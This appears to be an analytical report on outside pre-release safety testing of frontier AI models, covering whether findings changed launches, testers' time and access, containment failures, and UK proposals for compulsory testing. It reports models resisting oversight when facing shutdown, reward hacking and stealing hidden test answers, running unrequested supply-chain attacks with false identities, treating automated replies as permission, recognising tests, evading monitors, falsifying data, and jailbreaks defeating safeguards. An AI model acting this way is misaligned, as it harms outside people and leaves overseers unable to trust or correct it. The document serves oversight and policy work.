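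| GPT-6 Astra | Full hacking abilities for a limited group | Critical rating for hacking | OpenAI, AISI and four private organisations | Strong hacking ability, in AISI's tests |
| Meta's Muse | Later date | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | No outside test tied to the delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | More deceptive; exceeded its authorised scope | OpenAI | No published scores |
| Unnamed Anthropic models, November 2026 | Later date | Misuse classifiers below standard | Anthropic | Nothing about the pause in releases |

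## Findings published while the launch went ahead

When outside testers report something worrying about a model, the developer may still launch it on schedule. In this section, a published finding has no visible effect if the launch went ahead and neither the developer nor the tester reported a change that resulted from it. The developer may still have changed something without announcing it.

SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a change in the model before launch. According to SecureBio's own *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening when OpenAI's separate classifiers were off. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 and received updated launch candidates on 6 November. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request when SecureBio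 retested it. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. Customers may have noticed no difference, because versions with the full safeguards had refused all along.

If a finding has no visible effect, there are five possible explanations:

- **Below a threshold:** the result was real but too small to require action under the developer's policy.
- **Reassuring:** the testers found less danger than they were looking for.
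- **Covered by other safeguards:** the public product has protections that the testers had switched off or did not examine.
- **Too late:** the developer received the result when it could no longer act without postponing the launch.
- **Disregarded:** the developer had a serious finding in time and no good reason to leave it alone.

Several of these explanations can apply at once. A company is unlikely to announce that it disregarded a finding, so outsiders can conclude that it did only by ruling out the other four.

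The date of publication helps less than one might expect, because testers usually tell the developer first.

| Finding | Model's public release | Finding published |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024, 28 days after |
| Apollo on o1 | 5 December 2024 | Same day |
| US and UK institutes on o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024, 13 days after |
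| METR on o3 | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | None; a related model followed on 9 June 2026 | April 2026, about two months before the related model |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026, 13 days before |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra's conduct | 3 September 2026 | Same day in OpenAI's card; AISI's own report 25 days after |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | 3 September 2026 | 1 December 2026, 89 days after |

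### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and o3

The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before Anthropic released it in October 2024. Each ran its own tests of biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. They compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these results:

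| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are small. On the American hacking challenges, the upgraded model solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. In biology, the model usually scored well below human experts, but it sometimes scored above them when the American institute gave it bioinformatics tools. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

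Publicly available jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British institute could routinely circumvent them. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the shortcomings in biology and safeguards alarming. The institutes described the jailbreak results as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Both views are reasonable, because safeguards can be weak even if other developers' safeguards are too.

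The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release but don't say how long before. Anthropic acknowledged the testing in its launch documents, but no documented change resulted from it. The best explanation is that the results fell below a threshold. A jailbreak matters less if the model can do little more than its publicly available rivals, and Anthropic did not apply its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections to any model until Claude Opus 4, seven months later. The biology scores with added tools fit that explanation least well. They came from a pilot method, which may be why nobody treated them as decisive, but they deserved a public response.

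OpenAI published Apollo's results for o1 in the model's system card on launch day. Apollo gave o1 a goal and let it discover that its developers planned to shut it down for pursuing that goal. In 5% of runs, o1 tried to deactivate a mechanism for overseeing it. Apollo thought a catastrophe unlikely because o1 wasn't capable enough of acting on its own, though Apollo hadn't designed its tests to measure that directly. This was a fair reason to launch o1, but it wouldn't apply to a more capable model with the same tendency.

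The institutes' joint test of o1 followed on 18 December, according to AISI's list of publications. o1 solved 18 of the 40 public hacking challenges (45%), clearly more than the models tested in October. This was still far from the automated break-ins measured in later tests.

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 on the model's launch day in April 2025. It found that o3 cheated in roughly 1–2% of its attempts by reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Occasional cheating on coding tests is hardly a reason to stop a launch, but the problem persisted, and by the following summer it had made one of METR's main measurements unusable.

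### The test that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve to the results, with the success rate falling as tasks get longer, and takes the time horizon from the point where the curve reaches 50%.

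METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests used to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
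|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

An invented example helps explain the wide range. Suppose a model tries a day-long task 10 times. It cheats 3 times, and of the other 7 attempts, 4 succeed and 3 fail. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the model's time horizon is shorter than a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than a day. If the cheating attempts are discarded, the rate is 4 in 7, or 57%. METR had few informative long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left some of them with no data. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond anything METR tested.

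None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a stolen answer as a success overstates the model's ability, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. But it might have done the work honestly if it had found no answer to steal, and then a failing score would understate its ability. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In its system card of 9 July, OpenAI made the stronger claim that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached even the lower High threshold. METR's conclusion is compatible with that claim but doesn't confirm it.

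So the best explanation for the unchanged launch is that METR and OpenAI both placed Sol below the threshold that METR had considered. It wasn't a matter of timing, because METR published 13 days before the public release. Nor did METR treat the cheating as a reason for alarm. It took some comfort from the fact that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had caught and shared other incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. (OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.)

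METR qualified this reassurance with a warning that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. The warning became relevant in September, when OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on 54,218 tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, up from 2.8% for Sol, and in other tests Astra was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning.

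This resembles the pattern METR had described, though it doesn't prove concealment. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. That suggests the improvement is real, unless Astra also recognised tests without mentioning them.

In July, AISI reported that it too had found cheating, in all its evaluations of hacking ability. OpenAI says it penalised cheating when training Astra, so these findings may have influenced that later model. But when OpenAI built a new test of whether a model would attack the system grading it, it gave the break-in at Hugging Face as the reason and did not mention METR.

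### AISI's hacking results for Mythos Preview and Astra

AISI tests hacking ability with narrow tasks and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. It tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model solved 68.6% of AISI's expert-level tasks and was the first to complete The Last Ones, one of its ranges, according to Digital Watch. AISI later described that range as a small, weakly defended network, so the result showed that the model could link many steps into a complete attack, but not that it could beat a careful defender.

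Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to partners who defend networks. This restriction is the natural explanation for why the launch went ahead despite AISI's findings, because the main danger AISI measured was that attackers would get the model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the range, which AISI took as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. Restricting a single model gives defenders time, but perhaps only until a competitor's model matches it.

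AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in every completed run. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. "The models got past these barriers the moment we first tested them," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, in a statement that TRT Haber published in Turkish.

These results came out on 1 December, nearly three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have received them before launch, since it said AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model. The result for GPT-6 Astra was also unlikely to change that model's rating, because OpenAI had already placed it at its Critical level for hacking and limited access to its full abilities.

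OpenAI replied that the public version had tighter safeguards. AISI agrees in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its results don't reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on. This makes "covered by other safeguards" a plausible explanation, but neither statement reports a result with the safeguards on, which would show how much they help.

The people who most needed to act on the Zero Energy result may have been outside OpenAI, and it could help them even if it didn't change the launch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped AISI review the range's design, used the result to warn organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It advised them to take old systems offline, disconnect anything that didn't need the internet, and fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", as Infosecurity Magazine's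 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. The centre also cautioned that the test didn't show AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI also tested what Astra would do without being asked. It had seen models act outside their instructions to carry out supply-chain attacks, in which someone slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. In July 2026, AISI compared two ranges using seven models and 122 runs, with live internet access so that the models could download tools. It later discovered that some of the models had taken actions against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two unauthorised actions. AISI thinks the actions may have happened partly because nobody had told the models exactly how they could use the internet.

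AISI recreated the tempting situation for Astra in a simulation. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

OpenAI included the main findings in its system card when it launched Astra on 3 September. Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects outside the exercise, created false identities to deceive developers, and made useful contributions first to earn their trust. This happened in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly prohibited internet access, it happened in 2 of 500 runs.

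On 28 September, AISI published a report with higher figures than the September card. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The card's rate of 12% in 499 runs has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The tests, the model version or the counting method must have differed. This may be because AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI launched the model, but neither account reconciles the two figures.

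The totals don't show that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Its requests for permission are less reassuring because it didn't always wait for a real answer.

The main objection to the test is that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation. It often considered the possibility and sometimes found mistakes in the simulated environment. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. But AISI pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described real environments as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A model that attacks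 targets it believes are simulated could therefore harm real ones by mistake.

### OpenAI's case for launching Astra

OpenAI published AISI's findings, but it also argued that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* noted that the launch announcement highlighted OpenAI's own favourable results and left out the outside findings in the system card.

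In one of the favourable tests, the models ranked in the opposite order to AISI's results. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding system. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

The two results may both be correct. OpenAI tested whether a model would attack the equipment running the exercise, while AISI tested whether it would attack outsiders on what looked like the internet. Training that penalises cheating could plausibly stop a model from attacking the equipment without stopping it from attacking outsiders. AISI's 29.2% also depends on ability, because it is a rate of completed attacks, and a less capable model might have failed at some attacks that it was willing to try. But AISI also reported that Astra carried out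 a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At the least, AISI's result limits OpenAI's claim of better behaviour to the kinds of situation that OpenAI tested.

How well do the five explanations fit?

A claim that a result is "below a threshold" is hard to assess here, because OpenAI's Critical rating concerns what Astra can do, and the company doesn't say in its account of AISI's test what rate of unrequested attacks would have been too high for a launch.

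Some of the results were reassuring. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research, and clearer instructions almost eliminated the attacks. But customers won't always write clear instructions, and AISI's own staff had left a similar gap in their instructions in July.

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned that Astra's low rate was not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Apollo had little time and the model mentioned being tested so often. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples.

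"Covered by other safeguards" best describes why the launch went ahead. AISI had switched off the classifiers that are meant to block this behaviour. OpenAI also added a monitor to Astra's public version that reads the model's reasoning and actions and steps in when it detects severe misbehaviour. The company had planned for the danger, since its list of risks included a model that attacks a third party without being asked. But OpenAI gives no results for AISI's scenarios with these protections on, and it concedes that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to try.

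OpenAI published the first version of the findings on launch day, so that version did not arrive too late. The 29.2% figure came out after the launch, when OpenAI could still have restricted the product or explained the discrepancy. The system card's change log lists corrections and additions on 9, 22 and 29 September, none of which mentions AISI. The last entry, one day after AISI's report, added an appendix on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

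That sequence looks bad, but it doesn't show that OpenAI disregarded the finding, because the company may have checked the new agents against it without publishing the results. Test results for the successor model do little to settle the question. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI reported GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

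### Why launching unchanged can be right

A test is worth running if its result could change the decision, even if it usually doesn't. Suppose one launch in 20 has a serious flaw that only outside testers would find. Even if they always find it and the developer always acts, 19 launches in 20 will go ahead unchanged. The chance of seeing no change in 10 launches is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%, so 10 unchanged launches in a row would be weak evidence that the testing is useless.

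Changing a model also has drawbacks. A stricter classifier blocks more harmless work, and late retraining can introduce new faults that nobody has time to find. A developer that altered its model after every critical report would sometimes make it worse, and might become reluctant to invite critical testers. If a finding concerns a problem the developer has already planned for, the best response may be to confirm that the plan works and launch.

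All of this assumes that the developer would have acted on a worse result. A company that would launch regardless of what testers found will have the same record as a careful company with safe models until testers find a serious problem. A developer that wants credit for an unchanged launch therefore has to publish evidence that a worse result would have changed its plans.

| Developer's explanation | What it would need to publish |
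|---|---|
| Below a threshold | The threshold, fixed before the test, and the rule for scoring doubtful cases such as cheating |
| Reassuring | The tester's own conclusion, including how far the result can be trusted |
| Covered by other safeguards | The same test with the public version's safeguards on |
| Too late | The date the finding arrived, and the reason for not postponing the launch |

For a serious finding, the developer should also name who made the decision and say what would make them reconsider it. OpenAI already has some of this material in the internal report that its Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on when they judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. The company published a summary and withheld details that could help attackers. It is reasonable to withhold the details of an attack, but much less so to withhold a success rate.

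Astra would be a good place to start. OpenAI or AISI could rerun the supply-chain scenarios with the classifiers and the monitor on, and publish how many attacks succeeded. In an invented example, attacks succeed in 292 of 1,000 runs without the safeguards and in 12 of 1,000 with them. The safeguards would have prevented about 96% of the attacks, and readers could debate whether a 1.2% success rate was acceptable. Even if no attacks succeeded in 500 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which could mean many attacks for a model used by millions of people, if their tasks resembled the test.

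## How much time and access testers had

Testers sometimes have only a few days, so some of their findings reach the developer too late to change a launch. Other findings are too weak to act on because the testers had an old version of the model or because safeguards hid what it could do. A finding is most likely to change a release if the testers have enough time before launch, a version close to the final one, a way to switch off the safeguards, and some knowledge of how the system works.

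### What testers need

Running the tests takes only part of the time. Testers first have to adapt their tools to the model, and afterwards check whether a strange result came from the model or a bug. The developer then has to reproduce any problem and build a fix, which the testers should try to break. SecureBio had time to retest GPT-6.2 Astra because it had sent OpenAI its preliminary findings 18 days before launch.

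Charnock and colleagues say that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. The problem gets worse as models become able to work for longer. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours. Testers with three days could run many copies at once, but if they found a mistake in their set-up after the first batch, they would have no time for a second.

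Testing an early snapshot leaves the developer time to fix problems, but further training may make the results out of date. Results from the final candidate are accurate but come too late for the developer to do much about them. The obvious compromise is to test an early snapshot thoroughly, then repeat the most worrying tests on the final candidate. Testers also need a few days to explore the final candidate freely, because late training can introduce problems that the early snapshot didn't have.

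To measure capability, testers also need a helpful-only model with the classifiers off, and higher usage limits than ordinary accounts, so they can collect enough answers for a reliable result. Even then, they usually have what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, which means they can send requests and read the answers but can't look inside the model. With grey-box access, they can also see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal workings. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried this on a closed frontier model.

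Deeper access can partly make up for limited time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. Testers who ask 100 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but testers who can read the model's probabilities for each possible word could find it on the first try.

Testers can also go straight to the likely weak points if the developer describes its safeguards, training data and own test results. Developers worry that these details could leak, or that an evaluator who works for several companies will carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where testers read documents on site.

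### Documented access periods

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected information about how outsiders had tested eight companies' models.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Helpful-only model, no filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Model with its safety filters off |
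| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only model |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Helpful-only model |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Pre-release snapshots |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

These are the companies' own figures, and each is for the tester that had the longest access, so other testers may have had much less. xAI's figure of five weeks, or 25 working days, is the longest and also the hardest to check, because the company didn't name its evaluators. It conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' conclusion, based on public documents, that no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 working days.

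The companies also differed in which version outsiders tested and when. OpenAI gave outside testers early snapshots and final launch candidates of GPT-5, but the testing finished only after OpenAI's staff were widely using the model. xAI said its outside tests came before broad internal use and that it released the version tested in the last round.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers had published for individual models up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong.

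| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
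| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The median is eight days, but the table is too selective to establish the industry's usual practice. Seven of the 11 rows come from METR, and all of them concern OpenAI or Anthropic. Many models had outside testers whose access periods nobody disclosed. Those periods may be shorter, since companies have little reason to advertise brief access. They may also be longer, and the table leaves out AISI's months of work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025.

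The rows also measure different things. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch but may not have had all seven days to test it. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo had less than a week. For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it first received 20 working days before release, although it is unclear whether its access lasted until then. At the other extreme, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Apollo Research gave up trying to assess in the time available.

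Developers often had even less time to respond. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before launch and shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch. A few days may be enough to adjust a classifier or correct a system card, but hardly enough to retrain and retest a model.

### One-off tests and continuing work

A tester with a continuing arrangement already knows the safeguards and has working tools, so it can spend the days before launch on what has changed since the last model. It can also check whether old fixes still work. After working with both government institutes, Anthropic wrote that such partnerships are most effective when "technical teams work closely together", and that the institutes had materially improved the security of its systems.

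OpenAI's experience also suggests that longer access helps testers find and recheck flaws, though a company has reason to praise its partners. AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in about three months, or roughly one a week. At that rate, a one-week test would have produced about one report and left OpenAI little time to fix the flaw and let AISI try again. This estimate is rough because testers usually find the easiest flaws first, so the first week might have produced more.

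Ongoing testing by the same people also has drawbacks. Testers who rely on a company's goodwill may soften their criticism, and people who have studied a system for months may miss something a newcomer would notice. A developer could reduce both problems by also having a team that has never seen the system test it briefly.

### The tests that reached real systems

Switching off safeguards makes a test more informative but more dangerous. In summer 2026, AISI and several developers disclosed that models being tested by outsiders had attacked or misused real systems.

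AISI's incident happened during a comparison of hacking ranges that began on 25 July. The models had internet access and no hacking classifiers, and had to break into three connected simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Ticong. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

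GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions. In one, it used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed on the internet. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, although the set-up didn't work. OpenAI reports that AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

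Irregular's tests went wrong for a different reason. The security company had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share a name with a real website, so the model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. It then found login details and used them on the site. According to eWeek, Meta disclosed on 6 August that a similar break-in had occurred during a test by Irregular.

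Anthropic found three more incidents, involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and traced them to a misconfiguration in an outside tester's environment. The company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, whereas AISI caught its own problem in three days.

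Despite the halt, AISI started a test with Mythos 5 two days later, possibly because selected partners were already using the model. Reuters reported that the longer pause applied to outside cyber tests of unreleased Anthropic models, while the company's internal tests stopped only briefly.

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, the day after the halt and six days before it disclosed the incidents. The executive summary says the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties". *It was in the system card*, by onyxdigital, points out that the card also includes AISI's results on an early snapshot. Opus 5 completed AISI's range The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them.

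According to the blog, such results were accurate and public, but nobody used them to decide how securely to contain the models during tests. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to earlier models. AISI had published similar results for Mythos Preview in April, so developers and testers had months of warning that a model could do real damage if a test environment leaked. But the results for Opus 5 came out too late to prevent the incidents Anthropic found, and they measured what the model could do on request, not whether it would attack real systems by mistake.

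Accounts differ on when the pause ended. Reuters and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that outside testing was resuming, citing Anthropic's post of 31 August. Gizmodo wrote that the post gave no date. If the pause lasted until the end of August, outsiders who had not tested Mythos 5.1 before 23 July had almost no time to run cyber tests on it before Anthropic released it on 1 September.

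The incidents changed how developers handle outside testing. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in its models: they reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It tightened containment and monitoring and added rules for outside testers. OpenAI said it would review when testers must stop and how it approves internet access and the use of reduced safeguards.

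Better containment may make tests less realistic, though not necessarily less useful. AISI allowed internet access in July to imitate a real attacker, but later used a simulated internet. The simulation protected outsiders but gave GPT-6 Astra clues that it was being tested.

Anthropic also compared its models in simulations, where Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to Ticong. The incidents may have prompted this comparison and perhaps some of the improvement, but Anthropic had three cases of its own to learn from as well as AISI's.

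### How AISI lost early access and got it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. It limited the model to selected American organisations because the model could handle sensitive hacking and biology work. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons business committee, reported by ITPro, AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, stressed that no organisation outside the United States had access, so Anthropic had not singled out AISI.

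British officials were more pessimistic, suggesting in the Financial Times that American companies were becoming protectionist. Ticong noted that Anthropic's explanation was incomplete, since AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though it had also been limited to American organisations after a US government review.

AISI could presumably still have studied Fable 5.1, which was generally available and uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.1 blocks the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 allows, so AISI would have learned much less about the model's most dangerous abilities as an ordinary customer.

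The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before AISI did. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Politico reported the request two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

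The security argument is reasonable, since a government may want to fix its own systems before more people learn what a new model can do to them. AISI replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Britain also has systems to protect, and a model launched worldwide reaches attackers and defenders in both countries on the same day.

The request was only for American agencies to go first, but it could have left AISI no time to test, because the institute often had about a week or less before launch. This would have happened if American agencies had used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and the developer had launched immediately afterwards.

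The British government announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

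OpenAI said AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the company resumed sharing models. The statement doesn't show whether Anthropic did the same with Mythos 5.2.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Narayan defended the voluntary system but told Parliament on 8 July that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach. The incidents that summer and the loss of Mythos 5.1 strengthened the case for a legal duty. In a speech on 12 October, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit the government to compulsory testing. In November, MPs on the business committee went further and called for a regulator with the power to delay a deployment.

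The main argument for a legal duty to give testers access is that voluntary access is least dependable in the most important cases. A developer can withhold its most dangerous model, or withdraw access when a foreign government objects, and neither the public nor AISI can do much about it. One major developer also supports legislation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei used his November essay to propose laws covering risk assessments, testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

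A badly written duty could achieve little, however. If the law required only that outsiders test each model before release, a developer could comply by giving them three days with an old snapshot that had its safeguards on. The law would have to specify the time, the version and the depth of access. As eWeek noted, it would also have to specify whether testers examine the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection. The unauthorised actions in July were possible only because the models had tools and an internet connection.

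Companies that sign the EU code agree to give independent evaluators adequate time, information and access. Access can include the model version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can go without outside evaluators if they have shown that a model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if they can't find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work and several developers may need them in the same month.

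Longer tests also take up the developer's staff time and can delay a launch, and a company might respond by releasing its model later in Britain than elsewhere. A duty could base the length of the test on risk, so that a minor update needed a few days and a model with much stronger hacking abilities needed the full 20 working days or more.

Testing in Britain was still voluntary in early December 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. This is one of four principles he wants the G20 countries to agree on in Manchester in November 2027. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help, and does not announce a duty to be tested. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next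 G20 meeting. The Budget provided another £500 million for projects that include testing frontier models and defending public services against cyberattacks.

An international agreement would need American support to secure early access, and President Trump has dismissed the idea of international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A British law alone could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't stop the US government from asking a company to withhold the model from British testers. The company would then have to refuse the request or delay its British launch.

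## What an outsider can verify

When a system card says that outside testers found a flaw and the company fixed it before launch, the company is making four claims: the flaw existed, the company changed something, the change worked, and the testing prompted the change. A reader needs different evidence to check each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What the public usually gets |
|---|---|---|
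| The flaw existed | The testers' own report, with transcripts and the version tested | A general label, such as "universal jailbreak" |
| The developer made a change | A dated record of the change | The developer's word |
| The change worked | A retest by the same testers on the released version | The developer's own retest, or nothing |
| The test prompted the change | Internal records from before and after the testers' report | A finding and a fix mentioned side by side |

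Ordinary users can check very little of this. If a developer fixes a flaw before launch, users can't observe it in the released model. Even if a user obtained the testers' attack and saw it fail, they couldn't tell whether the fix had stopped it or it had never worked reliably.

### What testers may publish

Testers who work with unreleased models usually sign confidentiality agreements. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements. Under these terms, testers need the company's written approval before they publish. The confidential material includes the output of unreleased models, the testers' work with those models, and the terms of the contract.

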